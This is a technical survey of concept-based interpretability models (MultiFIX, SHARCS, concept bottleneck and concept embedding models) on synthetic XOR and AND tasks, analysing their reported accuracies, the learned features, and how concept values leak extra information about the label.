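Malafaia and colleagues extracted formulas from a hybrid autoencoder model with two image features, I1 and I2, and three table features. One would hope that one image feature tracks circles and the other tracks triangles. When the team plotted the images by their two feature values, they found something else:

- I1 is low for images with a triangle and no circle.
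- I2 is above about 0.8 for images with neither shape.
- I1 is greater than I2 for images with a circle.
- Among images with a circle, the features barely separate those with a triangle from those without.

These patterns suggest that the image block learned to sort images into three groups instead of detecting two shapes. The recovered fusion formula fits this reading. If a circle is present, the formula relies on the comparison of x1 and x2; otherwise, it relies on the triangle and the comparison of x3 and x4.

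If the formula computes "if circle, then x1 > x2; otherwise, x3 > x4 and no triangle", it differs from the intended rule only when the image has a circle and no triangle, x3 > x4, and x1 is not greater than x2. The formula then gives a label of 0 instead of 1. These cases make up 1/16 of the examples, so the simpler rule would still have a balanced accuracy of 0.93 with perfect concepts. A network can therefore come close to the right labels without learning to detect triangles next to circles, and the remaining error gives it only a weak signal to learn this.

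The table features were much cleaner. One matched x3 > x4, and the other two were inverted versions of x1 > x2 and x3 > x4. They may look clean partly because the team read them through short formulas, which can't easily express a mixture of two comparisons. But the model scored 0.020 higher with the formulas than with the original network blocks, so the formulas can't have left out much that mattered for the predictions.

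### How one number can carry several concepts

MultiFIX limits the number of features, but each feature is a real number and can hold more than one yes-or-no concept. Let c be 1 if the image contains a circle and t be 1 if it contains a triangle, and suppose the image block outputs

z = 2c + t.

Then z is 0 for neither shape, 1 for a triangle alone, 2 for a circle alone and 3 for both. The fusion block can detect a circle by checking whether z > 1.5, and a triangle by checking whether z is between 0.5 and 1.5 or above 2.5. No information is lost, so the fusion block can still apply the intended rule exactly.

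A formula written in terms of z would be correct but hard to read. For example, "No triangle and x3 > x4" becomes "z is below 0.5 or between 1.5 and 2.5, and x3 > x4". To see that this rule is about triangles, the reader first has to work out the code, usually by comparing z with images whose contents are known. Correlation would be a poor guide to the code, because z has a correlation of 0.89 with circles and only 0.45 with triangles, although it determines both exactly.

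An image block with two output features can also mix them. If it outputs c + t and c − t, where c is the circle feature and t the triangle feature, the first layer of the fusion block can recover c as half their sum and t as half their difference. The loss on the labels therefore does not favor separate features over such a mixture. Even without mixing, the number of models with identical predictions grows from 4 with one feature per modality to 8 × 8 = 64 with two, because the two features in each modality can take four combinations of signs and appear in either order.

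The Multifeature formula needed a tree three levels deep, while two levels were enough for AND and XOR. Malafaia and colleagues call the formula transparent but not easy to interpret. They suggest forcing the image block to produce simpler features and penalising complex formulas, but have not tested either remedy on this task.

### Why a third XOR input makes learning harder

A three-input XOR outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are true. In 2024, Malafaia and colleagues built one from "the image contains a circle", "the image contains a triangle" and the sum A. The autoencoder remedy that had worked for two-input XOR failed on this rule.

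If the three concepts are s, t and u, each +1 or −1 as before, the label is 1/2 + stu/2. No single concept or pair of concepts gives any information about the label. In two-input XOR, the table block can learn from an image feature that tracks circles, as the earlier gradient argument showed. With three inputs, tracking circles alone gives the table block no such signal, because the image features first have to respond to the combination of circle and triangle.

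Britton tested two versions of this problem with the 2025 dataset. Plain MultiFIX had a balanced accuracy of 0.515 on the version with two image concepts and one comparison, and 0.617 on the version with one image concept and two comparisons, x1 > x2 and x3 > x4. The test set had 200 examples, so a model that guesses would typically score about 0.035 above or below 0.5. The score of 0.515 is indistinguishable from guessing, while 0.617 suggests that the network learned something. Britton used the version with two comparisons for the rest of the thesis.

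### Training each block on its own targets

Britton's remedy, blockwise supervised training, gives each block something to learn directly. Every training example receives two extra bits, called feature targets, one for the image and one for the table row. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the image block to output the image target.
2. Train the table block to output the table target.
3. Train the fusion block to compute the label from the two targets.
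4. Join the blocks and, optionally, train the whole network on the labels.

Each block has its own training signal, so the blocks no longer have to wait for one another. To save time, Britton kept the pre-trained ResNet frozen throughout and trained only the layers after it.

With only one target per modality, three concepts have to fit into two bits. This is possible because

XOR(circle, x1 > x2, x3 > x4) = XOR(circle, XOR(x1 > x2, x3 > x4)).

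The "true" table target is therefore an XOR of the two comparisons. The table below shows the balanced accuracy, averaged over 80 runs per row, when Britton supplied the true targets for some or all of the 800 training examples.

| Examples with true targets | Blocks only | After end-to-end training |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.630 | 0.745 |
| 50% | 0.750 | 0.783 |
| 75% | 0.781 | 0.799 |
| 100% | 0.803 | 0.810 |

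Even with all the true targets, the score only reaches about 0.81, which errors in recognising the concepts could explain. If the table network gets each comparison right 91% of the time, it gets their XOR right about 84% of the time. Combined with a circle detector that is 97% accurate, this gives about 0.82 on the full task. The blocks in the thesis were trained differently, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that the targets had removed most of the difficulty of coordinating the blocks.

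Britton then replaced varying shares of the true targets with coin flips, which produced 20,000 noisy sets. The thesis measures how close these targets are to the truth with the same averaged absolute correlation it uses for learned features. For balanced bits, a correlation of 0.8 means that about 90% of the targets are right, or about 90% are wrong if the feature is inverted. When at least half of the training examples had targets, noisy sets that were accurate enough beat the baseline without end-to-end training. With end-to-end training, targets for a quarter of the examples could be enough.

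### Evolving the targets

On real data, nobody knows the true targets, so Britton searched for useful ones with GOMEA, an evolutionary algorithm from the same family as the one that produces the MultiFIX formulas. Each candidate was a list of 800 bits, two for each of 400 training examples, and the algorithm started from 36 random candidates. To score a candidate, Britton trained the network with the candidate's targets, then trained it end to end, and recorded the final loss on all the training labels. With the chosen settings, the search mostly flipped one bit at a time and kept each change that did not increase the loss. Each run lasted two weeks.

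On three-input XOR, the best balanced accuracy was 0.78, compared with a baseline of 0.617. This was about the same as when half the examples had true targets. All four runs found models that beat the baseline. Yet the best correlation between evolved and true targets was only 0.19, which means about 60% of the bits were right. The features that the network learned from such targets correlated much better with the true features, at up to 0.47 after blockwise training and 0.82 after end-to-end training. Balanced accuracy was still 0.50 after blockwise training alone.

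It seems that the targets mainly gave the network a useful starting point, and it learned the rest from the labels. Slightly informative features could be enough to get past the stage where no block has anything to learn from the others. Some details make it harder to say how much the evolved targets contributed. The scores of 0.78 and 0.82 are the best among all the candidates and may come from different models. Britton selected the 0.78 using the test set, so it is probably too high. In one variation of the experiment, some random initial candidates scored almost as well as the best evolved ones. The thesis includes no variation that uses the two weeks only for random restarts, so part of the gain may come from trying many starting points.

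The two-week runs made roughly 400,000 trials, but their targets stayed far from the truth. These runs scored candidates by training loss, and the search found wrong targets with a lower loss than the true ones. When Britton instead used the correlation with the true targets as the score, the same algorithm with 36 candidates found all 800 bits in every run, after about 103,000 trials on average. A shortage of trials therefore doesn't explain the wrong targets, and Britton doesn't expect a longer search by training loss to find the true ones.

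The method did not help on the easier tasks. On two-input XOR, scores with the best evolved targets were close to the baseline of 0.919 and to scores with the true targets. On AND, training with the true targets scored 0.845, compared with 0.930 for ordinary end-to-end training, and the evolved targets did slightly worse. Britton had tuned the training settings for three-input XOR and suspects that longer end-to-end training would close the gap. Still, the AND result means that a network given the correct concepts during training can predict worse than one given only the labels.

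### What accuracy reveals about the concepts

Britton found that targets closer to the true features did not consistently lead to better predictions. Three variations of the experiment on three-input XOR illustrate this:

| Change to the search | Correlation of targets with true features | Accuracy after end-to-end training |
|---|---|---|
| Score candidates before end-to-end training | Much higher | Slightly lower |
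| Use standard training settings | Lower | About the same |
| Both changes | Highest | About the same |

This finding concerns the targets used during training, not the features in the finished model. On the XOR tasks, the correlation between the model's learned features and the true ones rose and fell with performance. This was not the case on AND, where the average correlation fell as the search found targets with a lower loss.

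The difference between the tasks has a mathematical basis. Suppose the best possible guess about the circle from a model's image features is right with probability p. Let q be the corresponding probability for the table concept, which in three-input XOR is XOR(x1 > x2, x3 > x4). Because the image and the row are independent, the highest accuracy A that any fusion block could reach with these features satisfies

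2A − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

Neither factor on the right can exceed 1, so p and q must both be at least A. If a model's true accuracy on new data is 78%, its image features must be enough to identify circles at least 78% of the time, and its table features must do the same for the table concept. AND gives no such guarantee for accuracies below 0.833, the single-modality ceiling. Most of the AND models in Britton's search had accuracies in or near this range, which may be one reason their accuracy was such a poor guide to their features.

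Even on XOR, the guarantee is only that the information is present. The features may be inverted or store it in a code like z = 2c + t, so a researcher has to inspect them to learn what each one represents. Accuracy on three-input XOR also can't show that the bottleneck contains the two separate comparisons, because the label depends on the table row only through XOR(x1 > x2, x3 > x4). A model can be right every time with a single table feature that reveals neither comparison. The 2025 Multifeature rule is more demanding because each of the four combinations of shapes leads to a different rule for the table row. A model must distinguish all four to label every example correctly, though it could score 0.80 without doing so.

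## A table and a graph: the XOR-AND-XOR task

Three-input XOR is hard to learn because no block has anything to learn on its own. The XOR-AND-XOR task also combines several concepts, but it nests them. The label is the AND of two XORs, one for each modality. Dominici, Magister and colleagues (2023) designed the task in *SHARCS* to test a model that maps concepts from different modalities into one shared space.

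### From raw input to label

The dataset has 1,000 pairs, each with a table row and a graph (a set of nodes, some of them joined by edges). The row contains six random bits, of which only the first two matter. The graph has ten nodes and belongs to one of four families, each standing for one combination of two further bits. Graphs within a family differ by a few random edges.

Any one-to-one key between families and bits gives the same kind of task. In the illustrative key below, the first bit stands for a circle of four nodes and the second for a circle of six.

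| Graph family | Graph bits | XOR of graph bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ten unconnected nodes | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Circle of four, six unconnected nodes | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Circle of six, four unconnected nodes | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Both circles, joined by an edge | 1, 1 | 0 |

For example, an input might pair the row 1 0 1 1 0 1 with a graph that has a circle of four. The row's first two bits are 1 and 0, so the table's XOR is 1. The graph's bits are also 1 and 0, so its XOR is 1 too, and the label is 1 AND 1 = 1. If we change the row's second bit to 1, the table's XOR becomes 0 and so does the label. Changing any of the row's last four bits doesn't affect the label.

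If all combinations are equally common, a quarter of the examples have the label 1. Let a and b be the two table bits and c and d the two graph bits, each written as +1 or −1. The label is then

1/4 − ab/4 − cd/4 + abcd/4.

The term ab involves only the table and cd only the graph, so each block can start learning its own XOR while the other still outputs a constant. That isn't possible with the single XOR across an image and a table that Malafaia and colleagues first got stuck on. The network still has to find the right pair of bits in the table, since neither a nor b predicts the label alone, but there are only 15 pairs.

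### How SHARCS finds and shares concepts

SHARCS processes an example in four steps:

1. A separate encoder for each modality turns the input into a short list of numbers, the local concepts.
2. The model rescales each number relative to the other examples in the same training batch and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. A concept is thus high only when an example stands out from the rest of its batch.
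3. A second small network for each modality maps its local concepts to eight shared concept values.
4. The label predictor receives the eight values from the table and the eight from the graph and outputs the label.

The graph encoder sorts the nodes into types and counts each type. This suits the task well because, ignoring the random edges, the four families have 0, 4, 6 and 10 nodes on circles. The network also receives each node's betweenness centrality, which measures how often the node lies on a shortest path between two others. This helps because, without random edges, the centrality is 0 for an unconnected node, 0.5 for a node on an isolated circle of four and 2 for a node on an isolated circle of six.

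Training minimises the error on the labels plus a penalty on the distance between shared values that should match:

loss = label error + λ × average distance.

For XOR-AND-XOR, Dominici and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and computed the distance on a random 10% of the samples at each step. They trained all parts together.

The model is never given the two local XOR answers or, unlike a concept bottleneck model, named concepts. Its supervision comes from the labels and from translations in the dataset, which pair each table row with a graph that stands for the same two bits, and each graph with a matching row. The distance penalty appears to use these translations, since the row and the graph in an ordinary example usually stand for different bits, so there is no reason for them to lie close together.

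The translations give the model a strong hint about which table bits matter. A graph carries no information about the last four bits of its matching row, so the model can map the two to the same place only by using the first two bits. The penalty therefore favors using those two bits, but it doesn't indicate that the model should combine them with XOR.

### Accuracy and completeness

Four single-modality baselines, two with a concept layer and two without, scored between 74.4% and 76.6%. As in the AND task, a model scores about 75% whether it always answers 0 or computes its own half of the rule perfectly, so these scores don't show whether the baselines learned anything.

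Dominici and colleagues compared SHARCS with three other multimodal models. The "simple" model combines ordinary features from the two modalities, the "concept" model uses local concepts without a shared space, and the "relative representations" model describes each input by its similarity to a set of reference examples. The table shows means and standard errors over five runs.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Completeness (%) |
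|---|---|---|
| Simple | 99.3 ± 0.5 | – |
| Concept | 99.0 ± 0.8 | 88.0 ± 2.0 |
| Relative representations | 99.5 ± 0.3 | – |
| SHARCS | 98.7 ± 0.5 | 96.0 ± 1.0 |

The test set has 200 examples, so the best and worst accuracies differ by fewer than two mistakes. The task is too easy to rank these models by accuracy. On a harder task, deciding whether a caption describes the object in an image, SHARCS scored 90.2%, the concept model 90.1% and the simple model 59.5%. SHARCS's gain over the simple model on this task therefore seems to come from the concept layer, not the shared space.

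A model could score highly on XOR-AND-XOR without learning the rule. Six bits and four graph families make only 64 × 4 = 256 combinations, and 800 random training examples would cover about 96% of them. A model that recognised the families, memorised the label of every combination it had seen and answered 0 for the rest would score about 98.9%. SHARCS probably doesn't work this way, since its label predictor has only ten hidden units. Testing it on combinations kept out of training would show whether it learned the rule.

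Completeness measures how well the learned concepts predict the label, ignoring small differences between examples. Dominici and colleagues group examples with similar concept values into clusters and train a decision tree to predict the label from the cluster alone. Always answering 0 gives about 75% accuracy, so the meaningful range is 75% to 100%. SHARCS covers 84% of that range and the concept model about half. Since both models predict the labels almost perfectly, the concept model must rely more on fine differences within its clusters. A person who inspects only the clusters would miss these differences.

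### When one modality has to stand in for the other

Dominici and colleagues also tested SHARCS with what they call a missing modality. In the usual version of this test, as *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) defines it, a model trains on all modalities, but one is absent from every test example. No model could do well on XOR-AND-XOR under those conditions, because the table contains no information about the graph's bits. The best possible accuracy would be 75%.

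The SHARCS test replaces a missing input with the same information in the other format. If the graph is missing, the model receives a second table row that represents the graph's two bits. SHARCS maps this row into the shared space, finds the training graph whose shared values are closest, and passes that graph's values to the label predictor. The test therefore measures how well SHARCS translates between formats, not whether it can infer missing information.

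A wrong translation changes the label only if the other modality's XOR is 1, which happens half the time. If the rest of the model works perfectly, the share of retrieved examples with the wrong XOR is therefore twice the error rate. The last column below shows this share for each model's two published scores, one for each missing modality.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Implied share with wrong XOR |
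|---|---|---|
| Concept | 68.0 ± 2.0 and 57.0 ± 6.1 | 64% and 86% |
| Relative representations | 80.1 ± 6.4 and 82.8 ± 2.2 | 40% and 34% |
| SHARCS | 98.6 ± 0.9 and 91.9 ± 1.2 | 3% and 16% |

Picking training examples at random would give the wrong XOR half the time and an accuracy of 75%. The relative representations do only moderately better than that, and the concept model does worse. This can happen because nothing in its training makes the two sets of concepts line up, so one set may be inverted relative to the other. SHARCS clearly learned to match the formats, although 91.9% makes its weaker direction look better than it is. Its advantage is unsurprising if the distance penalty trained it on this kind of translation.

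### Does the model form the two intermediate answers?

A single XOR across two modalities tests whether a model combines them. The nested task raises a further question, namely whether the model first works out "the table's XOR is 1" and "the graph's XOR is 1" and then combines these answers. At least two internal solutions produce the same labels:

- The encoders compute the two XORs, and the label predictor computes only the AND.
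- The encoders pass on the original bits, and the label predictor does all the logic.

High accuracy shows only that the shared values contain both XORs, which the original bits also contain. When the graph's XOR is 1, the label equals the table's XOR, so a model that cannot recover the table's XOR from the table's shared values must make mistakes on those examples. If A is the model's accuracy and p is the best possible accuracy for recovering the table's XOR from those values, then p ≥ 2A − 1. For A = 0.987, p is at least 0.974, and the same holds for the graph.

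Completeness doesn't distinguish the two solutions either. A decision tree given clusters for the four combinations of table bits and the four graph families can compute both XORs and the AND itself, so it would reach 100%. The translation test also fails to distinguish them, because a model passes whether it matches inputs by their two bits or only by their XOR.

The best evidence for intermediate answers comes from examples in which Dominici and colleagues observed SHARCS retrieving table rows that don't match a graph's bits but share its XOR answer of 0. This suggests that the model places 00 and 11 close together, as it would if it had computed the XOR. They also describe a decision tree that first separates nearly all examples in which both XORs are 1, then splits the others by which XOR is 0. Any accurate tree would need the first split, because it separates the labels. The later splits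 are more suggestive, but clusters based on the original bits could also produce them. Dominici and colleagues don't report whether the shared values still distinguish a row that starts with 10 from one that starts with 01, which would be a simple check.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, used a more direct test on a similar nested task. Their network receives four objects w, x, y and z and must output whether (w = x) = (y = z). They run the network on two inputs, copy part of its internal state from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. For example, in (A, A, B, B) the objects within each pair are equal, so the answer is "true". If the copied state represents an unequal left pair, the answer should become "false".

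The intermediate answer may be spread over many neurons, so the method keeps the network fixed and searches for a rotation of its internal state that gathers the answer into a few directions. The score is the share of swaps that have the predicted effect. In this task, the score expected by chance is about 0.5.

| Proposed content of the first layer | Best score |
|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 |
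| Left equality only | 0.99 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 |

Geiger and colleagues then checked whether the state for "left pair equal" simply stored the two objects. They could not extract the first object's identity from it, with scores no higher than 0.51. In a language model that judged whether one word implies another, the same check scored up to 0.98, so the apparent relation was mostly two stored words. Tests on XOR-AND-XOR must also distinguish a computed answer from the inputs used to compute it. The scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three runs on the data used to find the rotation, but this can hardly explain a gap between 1.00 and 0.52.

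The test depends on restricting the search to rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) reran the equality task with flexible non-linear maps and scored over 80% even on untrained networks. They also proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task. But simpler maps began to work as training went on. A high score is therefore still evidence that a network has formed an intermediate answer if the map is simple, but not if it is sufficiently complex.

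There may also be no single correct account of the intermediate steps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on plain XOR and searched it exhaustively. They found 85 sub-networks that each computed XOR perfectly, and each sub-network could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 consistent ways on average. Swapping tests didn't settle which algorithm the network used, because two rival algorithms both passed perfectly, with 159 possible locations between them. Networks trained on several logic gates at once allowed fewer explanations, up to about four gates. A version of XOR-AND-XOR with several labels computed from the same two XORs might therefore constrain the intermediate answers more than a single label does.

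### Multimodal concept models since 2023

Dominici and colleagues presented SHARCS at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2023, so its accuracy comparisons cover only methods available by then. Later work has mostly moved to large pretrained models and real data. *SPARC* (2025) extends the shared space to existing models, so that a given dimension stands for the same concept in different vision models and in text. *Graph Integrated Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) reports results on photographs and chest X-rays. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) places concept layers on both images and text and averages 71.08% on four benchmarks, 2.48 points above the strongest earlier concept model. These scores can't be compared with those on XOR-AND-XOR.

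Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, still describe such models as "largely unexplored in multimodal settings". On news articles with photographs, their basic concept model classified 98.1% of examples correctly, against 98.5% for a similar model without a concept layer. Unlike the SHARCS experiments, they also measured how accurately the model detects each concept and how much extra information about the label the concept values carry. But the reference values for these concepts come from other AI models' similarity scores, so any error in those scores would be treated as correct, whereas the designer of XOR-AND-XOR knows the true value of every bit.

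## XOR with the concepts supplied: concept bottleneck models and learned logic gates

Unlike MultiFIX and SHARCS, concept bottleneck models are trained with the true concept values, which should make XOR much easier to learn. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained two standard bottleneck models on a two-concept XOR, and both predicted the concepts well but the label only at about chance level. The team's own design, the concept embedding model, scored 99%. Much of this gap follows from the design of the experiment, and the data are simple enough to calculate how much.

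### Three datasets and what their concepts determine

In the XOR dataset, the input is two random numbers between 0 and 1. The two concepts are whether each number is above 0.5, and the label is their XOR. The concepts determine the label completely.

The Trigonometry dataset starts from three hidden numbers, h₁, h₂ and h₃, drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. The model receives seven values: h + sin h and h + cos h for each hidden number, and the sum of the three squares. Since h + sin h always rises with h, these inputs determine the hidden numbers exactly. The concepts are whether each hidden number is positive, and the label is 1 if h₁ + h₂ is positive. If h₁ and h₂ have the same sign, the concepts determine the label. If the signs differ, which happens half the time, the label depends on which number has the larger absolute value, which the concepts don't include. The best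 possible accuracy from the true concepts is therefore 75%.

The Dot dataset uses two random vectors in the plane, v₁ and v₂, and the model receives their sum and their difference. Each concept records whether one of these vectors is within 90 degrees of its own fixed reference vector. The two reference vectors, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), point in opposite directions. The label is 1 if v₁ and v₂ are within 90 degrees of each other.

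These concepts don't determine the label either. If exactly one concept is true, both arrows lie in the same half of the plane, and the angle between them is under 90 degrees three quarters of the time. Otherwise the arrows lie in opposite halves, and the angle is under 90 degrees a quarter of the time. So the best guess from the concepts is their XOR, which is right 75% of the time.

### Scalar, hybrid and embedding bottlenecks

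The simplest bottleneck is scalar, with one number for each of the k concepts. A Boolean model rounds each concept's probability to 0 or 1. A fuzzy model keeps the probability, which it computes from the encoder's raw score zᵢ as

ĉᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−zᵢ)).

A hybrid bottleneck adds γ free numbers that have no concept labels:

ĉ = (ĉ₁, …, ĉₖ, u₁, …, u_γ).

In a concept embedding model, each concept has two vectors of m numbers, one for "true" (ĉᵢ⁺) and one for "false" (ĉᵢ⁻). The model computes the concept's probability p̂ᵢ from both vectors and passes on a mixture of them:

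ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ ĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ) ĉᵢ⁻.

To intervene on a concept, a person sets p̂ᵢ to 0 or 1, which selects one of the two vectors. To prepare the model for this, training replaces p̂ᵢ with the true concept value at random a quarter of the time. On the toy datasets m was 128, so two concepts became 256 numbers, and the hybrid bottleneck had the same total width. Training minimised the sum of the label error and the concept error, weighted equally. Every model used a single linear layer as its label predictor.

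### How much of the gap comes from the label predictor

The table compares the published label accuracies, in percent, with the highest accuracy possible given the true concepts. Each dataset had 3,000 examples, 600 of them for testing.

| | XOR | Trigonometry | Dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True concepts, any label predictor (in theory) | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| True concepts, linear label predictor (in theory) | 75 | 75 | 62.5 |
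| Boolean | 51.3 | 77.8 | 48.0 |
| Fuzzy | 51.4 | 98.4 | 48.2 |
| Hybrid | 99.2 | 98.7 | 96.7 |
| Concept embeddings | 99.2 | 98.4 | 97.1 |
| Same width, no concept labels | 99.3 | 98.5 | 97.6 |

Concept accuracy was similarly high for all the concept-based models. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report the advantage in label accuracy as up to 45 points on Dot, although their published scores differ by 49. They attribute the gaps partly to labels that are not a linear function of the concepts and partly to missing concepts.

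On XOR, only the first of these causes applies. A linear threshold can get at most three of the four rows of the XOR truth table right, for example by computing OR, so even two perfect Boolean concepts give at most 75% accuracy. A label predictor with one hidden layer would remove this limit. The published comparison doesn't include a scalar bottleneck with such a predictor, so the 48-point gap on XOR is not evidence that scalar concepts carry too little information for the task.

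The scalar models scored 51% instead of 75% because of their training loss. Neither concept alone predicts an XOR label, so a linear layer minimises this loss by setting its weights to about zero and giving every input a probability near 1/2. Small imbalances in the data then determine which label it predicts. The Boolean model's confidence interval has zero width, which suggests that all five runs got the same 308 of 600 test examples right. A model that gives the same answer to every input would produce this pattern.

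Both causes apply to Dot. The best predictor from its concepts is an XOR, so a linear predictor can reach only 62.5%, where a better one could reach 75%. Of the 49-point gap, up to 27 points could therefore come from the label predictor and its training. At least 22 points, from 75% to 97%, must come from information that the concepts don't contain.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues list Trigonometry alongside XOR as a non-linear task, but a linear predictor can make the best possible use of Trigonometry's true concepts. The Boolean model's score of 77.8% is consistent with the 75% limit, since the standard error on 600 examples is about 1.8 points. The fuzzy model has the same three concepts and the same kind of label predictor but scores 98.4%, so its concept values must carry information beyond the true concepts.

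The team built the Trigonometry dataset to show that fuzzy concepts can do better than Boolean ones, and the Dot dataset to show that embeddings can do better than fuzzy concepts. The datasets show that both are possible, but they can't show how often such conditions occur in practice.

### How a concept value can carry extra information

This surplus information about the label, which a concept's numerical value carries beyond the concept's own meaning, is called leakage. Suppose a fuzzy model on Trigonometry sets each concept's value to 1/(1 + e^(−h)), and its label predictor outputs 1 if the first two values sum to more than 1.

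| h₁ | h₂ | True concepts | Fuzzy values | Sum | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.88, 0.38 | 1.26 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 1, 0 | 0.62, 0.12 | 0.74 | 0 |

Both rows have the same true concepts but different labels. The model predicts both labels correctly, as it does for every input, because the two values add up to more than 1 exactly when h₁ + h₂ is positive. Rounding the values would also give perfect concept accuracy. The value 0.62 encodes how large h₁ is, but a reader would take it as uncertainty about whether h₁ is positive.

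The Trigonometry task is a variation on an experiment by Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Earlier that year, Margeloiu and colleagues had observed that concept values encode more than the concepts when the encoder and the label predictor train together. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that this can also happen when the two train separately.

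Their clearest test used handwritten digits with all the fours and fives removed. The two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", both false for every image, and the label was whether the digit was odd or even. The team trained the concept encoder without the labels, then trained a second network to predict the label from the two concept probabilities. This second network reached 69% accuracy, although the true concepts allow only 50%. The probability of "four" depends on how close an image is to the model's boundary for fours, so it also reflects the digit's general shape.

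In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues used three independent concepts and a label that was true if at least two of them were, but supplied only two of the concepts. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A network given the true values of the two concepts scored 0.875, the theoretical maximum with only that information. A fuzzy bottleneck model trained with the same two concepts scored 0.999. Each of its two bottleneck values also predicted the missing third concept, with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a free number to the bottleneck to hold the missing concept did not help, because the number didn't reliably encode it.

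An obvious remedy for leakage is to round the concept values. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tests this on datasets whose concepts are uninformative by design. Label accuracy is high with fuzzy values and drops to about 0.5 with rounded ones, as it should. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) treats a model with separately trained, rounded concepts as free of leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues were more doubtful, finding that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, defined by random cuts through the input space, captured a surprising amount of information about the digits. In that case the true concept values carry the information, so nothing leaks in the strict sense, but a reader may mistake a useful concept for a meaningful one.

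### Leakage on XOR, and how the measures treat it

Leakage can also get a linear label predictor past the 75% limit on XOR. In the constructed example below, the predictor outputs 1 if the two values add up to more than 1.25.

| True concepts | Fuzzy values | Sum | Model's label | Label after correcting both concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.49, 1 | 1.49 | 1 | 0 |
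| 1, 0 | 1, 0.49 | 1.49 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.51, 0.51 | 1.02 | 0 | 1 |

The model predicts every label correctly, and every concept correctly after rounding. But if a user replaces its fuzzy concept values with the true ones, label accuracy falls from 100% to 25%, because the predictor relied on distinguishing 0 from 0.49 and 0.51 from 1.

The fuzzy model in the experiment did not reach this solution. The concept loss discourages it, since 0.51 is a poor prediction for a concept that is true. The label loss also does little to move the encoder towards it, because its gradient reaches the encoder multiplied by the label predictor's weights, which are close to zero once the predictor has converged to a probability of 1/2.

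Most proposed measures of leakage compare what the learned values reveal about the label with what the concepts reveal. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

which is the drop in uncertainty about the label y when someone who knows the rounded concepts c also learns the fuzzy values ĉ. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use the same formula with the true concepts as c.

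On Trigonometry, the true concepts leave 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the label, so at most 0.5 bits can leak. The fuzzy model is 98.4% accurate, which by Fano's inequality leaves at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty, so it must have leaked at least 0.38 bits. On Dot, the true concepts leave 0.81 bits, and the same calculation shows that the concept embeddings leaked at least 0.62 bits.

On XOR, the leakage formula always gives zero, even in the constructed example where the concept values are plainly misleading. The true concepts already determine the label, so these values can't add any information about it. The measure therefore can't detect leakage on any dataset with complete concepts.

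Applying the formula to real models also requires estimating both uncertainties. Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and learned values together, then compare their losses. They tested this method on artificial data with 50 or 200 concepts, setting the leakage to 30 different levels. The estimates fell as the true leakage fell in nearly all configurations. XGBoost, a classifier built from many decision trees, was the most reliable. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the real quantity and shows how noisy the method can be on small datasets.

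Other measures do catch the XOR example:

- *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* separates leakage about the label from leakage between concepts. In the example, a first value of 0.49 instead of 0 reveals that the second concept is true, which is leakage between concepts.
- *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), which is mainly about concept labels that come from other AI models, ranks the concepts by their correlation with the label. It then trains linear classifiers on the least correlated concept, the two least correlated, and so on, and averages how far the learned values outperform the true ones. In the example, both learned values together give 100% and the true ones at most 75%.
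- *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares label accuracy before and after replacing every concept with its true value. If the label predictor uses what the concepts mean, accuracy should not fall. In the example, it falls by 75 points. The paper also retrains models on shuffled concept labels, which carry no information about the input or the label.

### Whether concept embeddings leak

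A concept embedding has far more room for extra information than a single number. The two vectors for a concept depend on the whole input, not just on the part that defines the concept. For XOR, one entry of the first concept's "true" vector could be 1 − c₂, and the same entry of its "false" vector could be c₂. The mixture would then be

p̂₁(1 − c₂) + (1 − p̂₁)c₂,

which equals the XOR label whenever p̂₁ is correct. The linear layer only has to read this entry, so the 75% limit no longer applies. In such a model, correcting the first concept would change the label as it should, but correcting the second would do nothing, because the entry gets c₂ directly from the input. The encoder could also store the finished label in both vectors, and then no correction would have any effect. All these models would score 100%.

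Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a concept alignment score to check whether embeddings are faithful. It groups examples with similar representations of a concept and measures how consistently the examples in each group share the same true value for that concept. Concept embeddings scored 96% on Dot, compared with 73% for the hybrid model. A high score shows that the representation contains the concept, but it may also contain other information. The fuzzy model, for example, scored 98% on Trigonometry, where its representation must have leaked information beyond the concepts.

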